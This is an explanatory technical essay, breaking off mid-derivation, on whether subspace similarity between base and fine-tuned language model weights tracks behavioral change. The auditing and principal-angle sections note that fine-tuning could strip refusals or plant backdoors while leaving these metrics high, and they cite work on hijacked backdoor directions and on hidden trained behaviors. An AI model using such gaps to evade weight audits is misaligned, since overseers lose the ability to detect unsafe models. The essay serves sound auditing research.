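# Do Subspace Similarity Metrics Miss Behaviorally Important Fine-Tuning Changes?

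## Weight matrices, fine-tuning and the inference in question

A subspace similarity metric measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a matrix's dominant structure survives a change to the matrix. Researchers use such metrics to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, a mathematics specialist or a model that refuses dangerous requests. The score is often close to 1 after fine-tuning, and some researchers take this as a sign that training changed little of importance. Whether they are right depends on what the matrices do inside the model, what the metric measures, and what counts as a change in behavior.

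### What a weight matrix does

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of activations, often a few thousand numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector.

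Most of what the model has learned is stored in the weight matrices of these blocks. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, describe the usual set: query, key, value and output matrices in the attention block, and gate, up and down matrices in the feed-forward block. Each matrix W is a linear map that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The query, key, value, gate and up matrices take the shared vector as input and are said to "read" from it. The output and down matrices produce what the block adds back to the shared vector, so they are said to "write" to it.

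The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes this reading and writing explicit by factoring any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the singular values. For each triple (vᵢ, σᵢ, uᵢ), W takes the part of x that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. Wx is the sum of these outputs. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, describe each triple as a route from an input pattern to an output pattern, with the singular value as its gain.

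A small case shows the parts. Let W be the 2×2 matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). For an input (x₁, x₂) it outputs (3x₁ + 3x₂, x₁ − x₂), so the first output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the second only on their difference. The SVD recovers exactly this:

| Route | Input direction v | Output direction u | Singular value σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 0) | 3√2 ≈ 4.24 |
| 2 | (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

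The leading, or top-k, subspace is the span of the k singular vectors with the largest singular values. In the example, with k = 1, this is the line through (1, 1) on the input side and the first axis on the output side. A matrix in a real model has hundreds or thousands of singular values, and k varies between studies.

### The update and its size

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W to W′, and the weight update is ΔW = W′ − W. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which proposes a way to monitor fine-tuned models, starts from the fact that for the same input x, the two matrices' outputs differ by exactly ΔWx. In a full network, changes in early layers also alter the inputs to later layers.

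Two norms measure the size of an update ΔW. The spectral norm, ‖ΔW‖₂, is the update's largest singular value, which is the greatest length ΔWx can reach when x has length 1. The Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, or equivalently of all squared singular values. The two norms are equal if the update acts along a single direction. If it spreads evenly over r directions, the spectral norm is smaller by a factor of √r, so an update with a large Frobenius norm can have a modest effect on any one input of length 1.

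Fine-tuning updates are mostly small relative to the weights they modify. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured seven publicly released pairs of base and instruction-following models and found updates of 1–13% of the size of the weights. Models given long specialist training on code or mathematics are an exception, with updates about as large as the weights.

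### How models get fine-tuned

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability that the model gives to the tokens of each answer. The procedure is the same whatever the answers say. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, used it on the same harmful prompts to train some models to comply and others to refuse.

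Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model's starting probabilities.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution. Training makes answers that pass the check more probable.

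Any of these methods can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the update ΔW to the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training adjusts only B and A, while W stays frozen. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The stages can differ greatly in how much they change the weights. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with a published checkpoint after each stage, Altaf found that SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage each changed them by less than half a percent.

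### How researchers measure behavior

Accuracy is the share of test problems that a model answers correctly. The refusal rate is the share of prompts, usually harmful ones, that it declines to answer. Safety researchers also report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. These measures reduce a long output to a yes-or-no label, so they don't detect changes that leave the label the same.

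Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' next-token probabilities. For the same preceding text, let P(t) be the base model's probability that the next token is t, and Q(t) the fine-tuned model's. Then KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Averaged over many positions and prompts, KL divergence picks up shifts that leave accuracy unchanged. It also picks up shifts that hardly anyone would care about, such as a change in the relative probability of two synonyms.

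Fine-tuning can appear to change a model's behavior a little or a lot, depending on the measure. Altaf compared the base and instruction-following versions of Qwen3-0.6B, each with a suitable prompt format. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 59.5% to 64.5%, a modest change. On ordinary encyclopedia text, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) rose from 18.1 to 50.1, a large change. The choice of test also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered a model's scores by 4–8 points on average across six benchmarks outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint left them essentially unchanged. A claim that a model "does nearly the same thing" after training is therefore incomplete without the prompts and the measure used.

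### The inference

The reasoning under examination has three steps:

1. Fine-tuning leaves the leading singular subspaces of the weight matrices nearly unchanged.
2. The leading subspaces carry what each matrix does.
3. Therefore the fine-tuned model does nearly the same thing as the base model.

Few authors write out all three lines. More often they measure or assume the stability of the subspaces, then describe the outcome with words such as "preserved" or "intact", leaving the reader to fill in the missing lines.

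Some of the clearest measurements come from image models. In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-Large, an image classifier, on eight datasets. They compared the subspaces that hold 95% of each matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) before and after training. Similarity was above 99.5% throughout the query, key and value matrices. They take this to mean that pretrained features remain intact and only their distribution changes.

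He and Cao make the stronger claim that, in language models, post-training (all fine-tuning after pretraining) only rotates bases that pretraining has already formed, so the singular vectors span the same space before and after. For a full-rank square matrix, the span stays the same regardless of training, because the singular vectors always span the whole space. A similarity score is therefore informative only when k is well below the full dimension.

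*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also provides good, direct evidence that individual singular vectors have identifiable functions. It matches singular vectors of attention heads in CLIP, a model that links images and text, to everyday concepts such as shades of red or winter scenes. On a bird-classification task where backgrounds mislead the model, setting the singular values of background-related vectors to zero raised accuracy on the group of images it classified least accurately from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of vectors at random lowered it slightly. The paper supports step 2 less strongly, because its method uses all 64 directions of each head and gives no special role to the leading ones.

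The same work then describes fine-tuning CLIP on flowers, pets and birds. It finds that the weight matrices' singular vectors are very stable and concludes that training does not drastically alter "the learned semantic basis". But most singular vectors of ΔW, the update to those same matrices, match the new subject, with concepts such as "alpine flowers" and "english bulldog".

### Where the inference gets used

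The first use is in designing fine-tuning methods. Because Ge and colleagues found the leading subspaces stable, CERSA discards the weak directions, freezes the leading ones and trains only a small core matrix that connects inputs to outputs. It averaged 90.6% accuracy across the eight datasets, against 90.2% for full fine-tuning. That result supports the view that the leading subspaces are enough for learning new tasks. But it also counts against step 3, because CERSA holds the subspaces fixed by design and the model still adapts to eight different tasks through the core matrix, with some help from a newly trained classifier on top. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* builds on the related premise that the part of an update useful for reasoning lies largely within the base model's spectral space. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) uses a similarity score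 to compare methods and treats a lower value as a larger departure from the original model.

A second use is to argue that post-training is superficial. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-following models by effective rank, a soft count of the directions a matrix uses, computed from the entropy of its singular values. The two versions had almost identical effective ranks; for one matrix in Qwen3-14B, the value was 935 both before and after post-training. They infer that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces and that it is "a superficial process". The first inference does not hold, because effective rank depends only on the singular values and would stay the same even if every singular vector were rotated to a new direction.

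"Superficial" also has a technical sense here that is easy to confuse with "small". The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to answer in. This is compatible with large changes in behavior. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training raised SmolLM3's score in mathematical reasoning from 58.4% to 82.8%, but still concludes that the more important effect of post-training was to make strong performance much easier to reach. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis without accepting step 3.

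A mistake could do the most harm in auditing. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and release it again, and an auditor may have the weights but no knowledge of the training data. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) already uses subspace alignment to trace a released model to its base model, a task that benefits from subspaces staying stable under fine-tuning. But if training can remove refusals without changing the leading subspaces, an auditor who treated the same high score as a sign of safety would approve a dangerous model. Published attempts to audit behavior from weights tend to use ΔW instead. Examples are the work of Bao and colleagues and *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post on exposing behaviors that a model has been trained to hide.

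### Two ways the inference could fail

The weak claim against the inference is that some update changes behavior substantially while leaving the leading subspaces nearly unchanged. For a single matrix, the 2×2 example can be modified to show this. Adding an update with rows (0, 0) and (−2, 2) changes the second row to (−1, 1). The singular values and leading subspaces stay the same, but the output for the input (1, −1) changes from (0, 2) to (0, −2).

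For whole networks, two findings together make the weak claim very plausible. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the noise in each matrix to the size of the real post-training update. GSM8K accuracy fell from 59.5% to 4–6%, while effective rank changed by only half a percent. Altaf did not report subspace similarity for the damaged model, but Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, found in image models that random updates leave the dominant subspaces far more intact than fine-tuning of the same size. If that carries over to language models, the damaged model would have had higher subspace similarity to the base model than the post-trained one.

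The strong claim is that ordinary training, with the usual methods, data and update sizes, produces such cases. The weak claim is enough to rule out the guarantee needed by an auditor who has to allow for deliberate evasion. But a researcher comparing non-adversarial training runs needs only a reliable rule of thumb, and examples built from random noise or a hand-made matrix are little evidence of whether the metrics provide one.

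The strong claim is well supported for singular values. Qi and colleagues studied 12 chains of post-training and found that the singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 at every step, including steps where behavior changed a lot. The evidence for singular subspaces is more mixed. *Who Built This Model?* reports noticeably lower alignment for developers' official instruction-following and reasoning models than for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a small instruction dataset, so the score does respond to the scale and variety of training. Turkoglu and colleagues use a high score as a sign that a model is reusing its pretrained features, but they interpret it only together with task performance, because it can also mean that the model has adapted too little.

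## Subspace similarity: definitions and what each version ignores

Several formulas are called subspace similarity, and on the same pair of matrices, one can return a perfect score while another returns the worst possible. Let the columns of Uₖ be the k leading left singular vectors of the base matrix W, and let the columns of U′ₖ be those of the fine-tuned matrix W′. Most of the formulas start from the k×k matrix UₖᵀU′ₖ, which contains the cosine between each base vector and each fine-tuned vector, and differ in how they combine these cosines. The same formulas apply to the right singular vectors, with V in place of U.

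### Principal angles and their average

Two lines through the origin form one angle, and two k-dimensional subspaces form k principal angles. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, define these angles one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to the pairs already chosen, until there are k pairs. Every angle lies between 0° and 90°. For example, a floor and a ramp with a 10° slope share a horizontal line, so their principal angles are 0° and 10°.

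Björck and Golub also proved that the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UₖᵀU′ₖ, so one small SVD yields all of them. The angles depend only on the two subspaces, because choosing a different orthonormal basis for either one changes the entries of the product but not its singular values. When a subspace is very stable, it is safer to compute the tiny angles from their sines, because the cosine is almost flat near 0° and rounding errors can swamp angles that small.

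The most common score, and the one that "subspace similarity" means here, is the average squared cosine, also known as the normalized overlap:

φ = ‖UₖᵀU′ₖ‖²_F / k = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The score runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. It comes from *LoRA* (2021), in which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation. For subspaces of different dimensions i and j, the paper divides by the smaller dimension. Hu and colleagues used the score to compare rank-8 updates with rank-64 updates, updates from runs with different random seeds, and updates with the base weights, but not to compare a model before and after training.

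Later work applied the formula to base and fine-tuned weights under new names. The "eigenspace alignment score" in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* takes each of the top 128 right singular vectors after training, sums its squared cosines with the top 128 right singular vectors before training, and averages the sums. This equals φ with k = 128. The "Spectral Stability Index" of Turkoglu and colleagues is φ with k = 32, averaged over the left and right singular subspaces.

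A high φ between two updates from separate training runs is informative because the updates have no built-in reason to overlap. It is less informative between W and W′, since W′ is W plus a usually small update and some overlap is therefore expected.

### Averages and single losses

Suppose that k = 200 and that training replaces one leading direction with one orthogonal to the original subspace, leaving the other 199 unchanged. The overlap is 199/200 = 0.995, even though the largest principal angle is 90°, the maximum possible. Tilting all 200 directions by about 4° each also gives an overlap of 0.995. The full list of principal angles distinguishes these two changes, but the average does not.

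A single direction can strongly affect a model's behavior. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears in the image. They compared the top five directions of a backdoored update with those of a clean update. Across six kinds of attack, most principal angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. Removing that direction from the update cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Keeping that direction alone restored the attack partially, so the backdoor also relied on the directions that the two updates shared.

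With k = 5, the average φ would still have dropped to between 0.60 and 0.82, because four angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. With k in the hundreds, one such direction would barely lower φ. Yang and colleagues also compared updates rather than full weights. In the full weights, a direction this important to the attack might not be among the leading ones.

The largest principal angle avoids the averaging problem and is sensitive to change, but it can be large even when little has changed. If the 201st singular value overtakes the 200th, one vector leaves the leading subspace, another enters, and the largest angle jumps to 90°, even if both singular values hardly changed.

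Turkoglu and colleagues average the scores for the left and right sides because fine-tuning can preserve one while rotating the other, but the average doesn't show which side moved. A score of 0.75 could mean 0.75 on both sides, or 1 on one and 0.5 on the other. Most studies also average over all the matrices in a model.

### Comparing individual vectors

The index-matched cosine compares the i-th singular vector before training with the i-th after it, using |uᵢ·u′ᵢ| on the left and |vᵢ·v′ᵢ| on the right, each from 0 to 1. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. Unlike the overlap, it is sensitive to rotation inside the leading subspace, but it is also sensitive to changes in order. If two neighboring singular values swap ranks, which happens easily when they are close together, the left and right cosines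 at those ranks fall to 0 even though every direction is still present. *From Weights to Concepts* avoids this by pairing vectors by weighted cosine similarity instead of rank, using each vector once.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, drop the one-to-one matching. They take each of the leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix (ten in their main analysis) and find its largest cosine with any singular vector of the base matrix. If this cosine is below a threshold ε, they call the vector an intruder dimension. Reordering the singular vectors does not affect this measure.

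A vector can have a low value and still lie within the space that the base vectors span. The base matrix's complete set of singular vectors spans the whole space, so every vector is a mixture of them, and Shuttleworth and colleagues note that such a mixture can have a low cosine with each one. For example, an equal mixture of the ten leading base vectors has a cosine of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with each. At a threshold of 0.5 it would count as an intruder, even though it lies entirely within the subspace those ten vectors span and a subspace measure would show no change.

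Similarity scores can also fall when the model's function hasn't changed. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes a fine-tuning method, gives the example of renumbering a network's hidden units. If the next matrix is renumbered to match, the model computes the same function, but the cosines between singular vectors generally fall. The paper recommends a definition based on subspaces instead. This only partly solves the problem for leading subspaces, because reordering the rows of W leaves its right singular vectors unchanged but reorders the entries of the left ones, so the left subspace generally changes too. The problem is more serious when comparing separately trained models than in fine-tuning, which starts from the base model's numbering, so there is no reason to expect the units to be reordered.

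### Sign, strength and pairing

The matrices W and −W have identical singular subspaces but give opposite outputs for every input. If W = UΣVᵀ, then −W = (−U)ΣVᵀ, and flipping a vector's sign doesn't change the line it spans. All principal angles are therefore 0°, the overlap is 1, and the singular values are the same. No ordinary training run would negate a whole matrix, but reversing a single route, as in the modified 2×2 example, also leaves these measures unchanged while reversing the output along that route.

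The index-matched cosine does not detect the reversal either. Yu and colleagues take absolute values because flipping uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of either vector alone is arbitrary. But taking the absolute value separately on each side also discards the relative sign of the two vectors, which matters because flipping only one of them reverses the output. The product (uᵢ·u′ᵢ)(vᵢ·v′ᵢ) would keep this information, since it is 1 for an unchanged route and −1 for a reversed one.

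Subspace measures also ignore singular values. Multiplying a leading singular value by ten makes the output along its direction ten times larger but doesn't change any subspace measure. Fine-tuning can make effective use of such changes. In one test by Turkoglu and colleagues, an image model learned to label the objects in photographs by adjusting only its singular values and training a new output layer. It scored 81.4%, compared with 77.5% for full fine-tuning.

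Some measures do account for the strength of each direction. *LoRA-X* (2025), on transferring adapters between image generators, describes a weighted similarity, ‖AᵀB‖²_F / (‖AᵀA‖_F ‖BᵀB‖_F), in which directions with larger singular values contribute more. According to the paper, this weighting may not suit adapter transfer, because an adapter can amplify features whose singular values are very small. Squaring also removes the sign, so W and −W still score 1.

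Third, subspace overlap ignores which inputs map to which outputs. Let W = 5u₁v₁ᵀ + 4u₂v₂ᵀ and W′ = 5u₁v₂ᵀ + 4u₂v₁ᵀ. These matrices have the same leading input plane and the same leading output plane, so the overlap is 1 on both sides. But W maps v₁ to 5u₁, while W′ maps it to 4u₂. The index-matched cosine detects this change if it is computed on both sides, since it stays at 1 on the left and falls to 0 on the right.

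Yu and colleagues built a fine-tuning method that uses the same freedom. It freezes the singular vectors and trains only a k×k block that rescales and recombines the leading ones. With 0.2% of the parameters, it came close to established methods on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Yu and colleagues say the block adds no new singular directions. That is true of the span, but the trained matrix's individual singular vectors are generally new mixtures of the frozen ones, so their own index-matched cosine could fall while the overlap stayed at 1.

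### The choice of k

A score of 0.5 can be strong evidence of preservation or no evidence at all, depending on the subspaces' dimension k. A random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space captures, on average, k/n of a unit vector's squared length, because each of the n dimensions accounts for an equal share. Averaging over the k basis vectors of a second, unrelated subspace gives the same value, so k/n is the expected overlap of two unrelated subspaces. This is about 0.008 for k = 32 and n = 4,096, but 0.5 for k = n/2. When k exceeds n/2, the two subspaces must share at least one direction, so the score can't be 0. At k = 0.75n, the lowest possible overlap is two thirds.

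When the two subspaces differ in dimension, the chance level is the larger dimension divided by n. In the *LoRA* paper, the top four directions of an update to GPT-3 had an overlap barely above 0.2 with the top 10% of directions in the base weights. Hu and colleagues conclude from this low score that the update does not contain the base matrix's top directions, but the score is about twice the chance level of 0.1.

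Some researchers choose k by energy, the sum of squared singular values, which can make k large. Ge and colleagues found that capturing 90–95% of the energy in ViT-Large often requires 10–50% of the dimensions, so the chance level is between 0.1 and 0.5. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) leaves out at most 0.25% of the energy, which makes k even larger for the same matrix.

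Turkoglu and colleagues prefer a fixed k of 32, arguing that the number of directions adaptation needs depends on the task, not the width of the model. They checked this choice by making k proportional to width, which changed the score by only 0.027 on average for five image models on one dataset. The score depended heavily on k for Presto, which is only 128 dimensions wide. The proportional rule kept four directions instead of 32, and the score fell by 0.52. Chance level fell by only about 0.22, from 0.25 to 0.03, so it can't account for the whole drop.

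Chance level is also a weak baseline for a matrix that started as a copy of the base. The random-noise test from the previous section is stricter. For seven models that Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned to classify crops, similarity averaged about 0.7 with noise and just under 0.4 with the real updates. This gap indicates that training rotated the leading subspaces far more than the size of the updates would suggest. Compared only with a chance level of at most 0.25, the same score would look like partial preservation.

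At the other extreme, keeping all the singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix makes the overlap 1 by definition, which is the problem with He and Cao's claim about shared spans. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025) similarly notes that the Grassmann distance, another summary of the principal angles, is zero for any two full-rank square matrices and is therefore useful only for lower-rank matrices, such as LoRA updates. In a rectangular matrix, the problem affects only the singular vectors on the shorter side.

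In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) kept all singular vectors when computing principal angles between language models before and after training. For square matrices, this procedure can only return 0°. They plot a rectangular feed-forward matrix, where the singular vectors on the longer side can give nonzero angles. They attribute the smallest angles, about 25–30°, to the leading singular vectors, but this does not follow, because principal angles are sorted by size and have no fixed link to the singular values.

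### Two scores that do not measure subspaces

The cosine of flattened weights is the cosine between two weight matrices, each written out as one long list of numbers. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is sensitive to sign, so W and −W score −1. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* reports values of 0.9993 between the base and instruction-following versions of Llama-3-8B and 0.9999 for Qwen2.5-7B, and concludes that fine-tuning only marginally alters the "underlying representation space".

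These cosine values don't support a conclusion that strong, because they mostly reflect how small the update was. If an update is perpendicular to W and has relative size ρ, the cosine is 1/√(1 + ρ²). A cosine of 0.9993 then corresponds to an update 3.7% the size of the weights, and 0.9999 to one of 1.4%. Even a 10% update would score 0.995.

The same cosine is more informative when applied to two updates instead of two sets of weights. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of LoRA adapters trained on documents, reports it alongside the subspace overlap because two adapters can use the same directions but change the weights differently along them. In the extreme case, an update and its exact reversal have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1.

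Effective rank, the soft count of directions from the previous section, is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. A matrix with singular values 3√2 and √2 has shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of about 1.75. Like effective rank, simpler rank counts ignore the singular vectors. Altaf counted the singular values above 1% of the largest and got 97% of full rank for a supervised fine-tuning update, compared with 99.6% for pure noise.

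| Measure | What it registers | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Principal angles (0° to 90° each) | Tilt of the leading subspace, angle by angle | Sign, singular values, input–output pairing, directions beyond the top k |
| Subspace similarity φ (0 to 1) | Average tilt | All of the above, and whether one direction moved a lot or many moved a little |
| Largest principal angle (0° to 90°) | The worst single loss | Sign, singular values, pairing, directions beyond the top k, and how many directions moved |
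| Index-matched cosine (0 to 1) | Rotation of individual vectors, including inside the subspace, and changes of order | Relative sign of uᵢ and vᵢ, singular values apart from their order |
| Largest cosine against all base vectors (0 to 1) | Leading vectors that resemble no single base vector | Order, singular values, and whether a mixture stays inside the old leading subspace |
| Cosine of flattened weights (−1 to 1) | Sign, and the relative size of the update | Which directions changed |
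| Effective rank (1 to full rank) | How evenly the singular values are spread | All directions, and the overall scale |

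## Why singular vectors are stable or unstable: the spectral gap

The same small update can rotate the singular vectors of one matrix by half a degree and those of another by more than 30°. The difference comes mainly from the spectral gap, σₖ − σₖ₊₁, the distance between the singular values on either side of the cutoff k. The leading subspace rotates more easily when this gap is narrow.

A 2×2 example shows the effect. Let diag(a, b) be the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let E be the matrix with rows (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0). Adding E to diag(a, b) rotates its singular vectors by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 0.02/(a − b).

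| Starting matrix | Gap | Rotation | Index-matched cosine | Change in output for any input of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | 1 | 0.57° | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| diag(1.01, 1.00) | 0.01 | 31.7° | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The last column is the same in both rows because E swaps the two coordinates of the input and divides them by 100, whichever matrix it is added to. Subspace similarity with k = 1 is 0.9999 for the first matrix and 0.72 for the second.

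The second matrix is so sensitive because it is nearly a multiple of the identity. If both singular values were exactly 1, every direction would be stretched equally, and any perpendicular pair could serve as the singular vectors. When the values differ by only 0.01, an update of similar size is enough to change the pair. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the leading direction of diag(1 + ε, 1 − ε) turns by 45° under an update whose norm is about 1.4ε, however small ε is.

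Statisticians meet the same problem when they estimate directions from data. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, drew 25 datasets from a two-dimensional distribution with equal spread in all directions, and the leading directions varied widely between datasets. They advise grouping directions with similar strengths and interpreting the subspace they span. This advice also helps with weight matrices. If diag(1.01, 1.00) were the top-left block of a larger matrix whose third singular value was 0.1, E would still turn the first two vectors by 31.7°, but the plane they span would not move. Szwagier and Pennec also suggest that, with 1,000 samples, eigenvalues less than 21% apart should count as equal, but that threshold describes sampling error and does not carry over to training.

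### What the theorems guarantee

Weyl's inequality (1912) limits how far singular values can move. For every i,

|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂.

The limit on how far the singular values can move holds whatever the gap. In the second row of the table, they move from 1.01 and 1.00 to about 1.016 and 0.994, well within the limit of 0.01, while the vectors turn by about 30 degrees. So stable singular values are not evidence that the singular vectors are stable.

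The Davis–Kahan theorem (1970) limits the rotation of eigenvectors when a symmetric matrix M changes to M + E. Choose a block of consecutive eigenvectors of M whose eigenvalues lie in an interval [α, β], and compare them with the eigenvectors of the same ranks in M + E. Suppose that all the remaining eigenvalues of M + E lie outside the interval by at least Δ > 0. Then the largest principal angle between the two subspaces satisfies

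sin θ ≤ ‖E‖₂ / Δ.

The distance Δ mixes the two matrices, because it runs from eigenvalues of M to eigenvalues of M + E.

Weight matrices are rarely symmetric, so the more useful result is Wedin's theorem (1972), which covers singular vectors of matrices of any shape. In the version that Chen and colleagues prove, the condition is ‖ΔW‖₂ < σₖ − σₖ₊₁, with both singular values taken from the base matrix. The largest principal angle then satisfies, for the left and right leading subspaces alike,

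sin θ ≤ max(‖ΔWᵀUₖ‖₂, ‖ΔWVₖ‖₂) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖ΔW‖₂).

The numerator is at most ‖ΔW‖₂. The denominator is the gap minus ‖ΔW‖₂, because by Weyl's inequality the update can raise the (k+1)-th singular value by up to ‖ΔW‖₂.

Wedin's bound sets a minimum for subspace similarity, because φ equals 1 minus the average squared sine of the principal angles. If the gap is ten times ‖ΔW‖₂, the largest sine is at most 1/9 and φ is at least about 0.988. If the gap is only twice ‖ΔW‖₂, the bound on the sine can be as high as 1, which doesn't restrict the angles at all. Researchers have also used the bound to explain why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes small updates, turns the leading subspaces so little.

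The simpler bound sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁), which uses the base matrix's full gap, is false. Suppose an update changes diag(3, 1) to diag(1.99, 2). The update's norm is 1.01 and the original gap is 2, so this bound would limit the sine to 0.505. But the second direction is now stronger, so the leading singular vector has turned by 90° and the sine is 1.

We can repair the formula either by keeping the reduced gap, as Wedin's theorem does, or by keeping the full gap and doubling the numerator. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2015) proves that doubling is enough for symmetric matrices. Examples like the one above show that no factor smaller than 2 works in general. In a preprint of the same work, Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) noted that some published papers had used the full gap without justification.

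Their version for singular vectors is weaker in a way that matters for weight matrices. For the leading k vectors on either side, it reads

‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖₂) · min(√k‖ΔW‖₂, ‖ΔW‖_F) / (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²),

where ‖sin Θ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared sines. The largest singular value, σ₁, appears in the numerator, so the bound deteriorates when σₖ is much smaller than σ₁. Take σ₁ = 10, σₖ = 1.1, σₖ₊₁ = 1.0 and an update of norm 0.01. Wedin's theorem limits every sine to 0.11. The squared version allows a typical sine of up to 1.9, which is no limit at all.

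### Limits on rotation, not estimates of it

All these results are upper bounds. A small bound guarantees that the subspace has stayed nearly in place, but a large or undefined bound does not show that it has moved. Yu, Wang and Samworth give the example of diag(50, 40, 30, 20, 10) changing to diag(54, 37, 32, 23, 21). The eigenvectors stay the same, yet the classical Davis–Kahan theorem gives no bound for the second to fourth, because the new fifth eigenvalue, 21, falls within the range of their original eigenvalues, 20 to 40.

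The bounds can also be very loose when they exist. In a simulation with 1,000 samples in 200 dimensions, Yu, Wang and Samworth estimated ten leading directions, for which ‖sin Θ‖_F can't exceed √10 ≈ 3.16. The median actual value was 1.80, equivalent to a subspace similarity of about 0.68. Their bound had a median of 7.30, and the classical bound had a median of 376 and was undefined in 25 of the 100 datasets. Both medians exceed the maximum possible value, so the bounds were typically uninformative.

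None of the theorems involves behavior. Singular vectors can rotate a lot while the output barely changes, as with diag(1.01, 1.00). By contrast, adding diag(0, 0.5) to diag(2, 1) leaves the singular vectors unchanged but changes the output for the input (0, 1) by 0.5, fifty times as much as E does.

### Which parts of an update turn the leading subspaces

Whether an update rotates the leading subspaces depends on both its size and where it acts. Writing ΔW in terms of the base matrix's singular vectors shows where it acts. The entry eᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ is the amount of output the update adds along uᵢ for an input along vⱼ. A cutoff at k divides these entries into four blocks. In the table, U⊥ and V⊥ hold the singular vectors beyond the top k.

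| Block | Input → output | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| UₖᵀΔWVₖ | leading → leading | Changes the leading singular values and mixes the leading vectors among themselves |
| UₖᵀΔWV⊥ | weaker → leading | Turns the leading subspaces |
| U⊥ᵀΔWVₖ | leading → weaker | Turns the leading subspaces |
| U⊥ᵀΔWV⊥ | weaker → weaker | Changes the weaker singular values and mixes the weaker vectors among themselves |

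"First-order" means proportional to the size of the update, ignoring terms that scale with its square. Only the two cross blocks rotate the leading subspaces at first order.

The formula behind the table comes from differentiating W = UΣVᵀ, a step that Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, use to design an optimizer for reinforcement learning. Let a be the small amount by which uᵢ turns toward uⱼ, and b the amount by which vᵢ turns toward vⱼ. For i ≠ j, the derivative gives two equations:

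eⱼᵢ = σᵢa − σⱼb and eᵢⱼ = σᵢb − σⱼa.

Solving them gives

a = (σᵢeⱼᵢ + σⱼeᵢⱼ) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²),
b = (σᵢeᵢⱼ + σⱼeⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²).

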